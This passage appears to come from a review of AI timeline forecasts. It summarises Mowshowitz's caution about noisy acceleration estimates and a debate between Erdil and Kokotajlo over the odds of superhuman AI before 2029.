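Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such AI in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He points out that past observations are noisy and that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically. In the example of ten doublings, raising the ratio between successive doubling times from 0.7 to 0.9 doubled the length of the takeoff, and one could hardly distinguish those ratios with a few months of data.

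In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the difference between their probabilities is not huge, and that even a 20% chance calls for serious plans.
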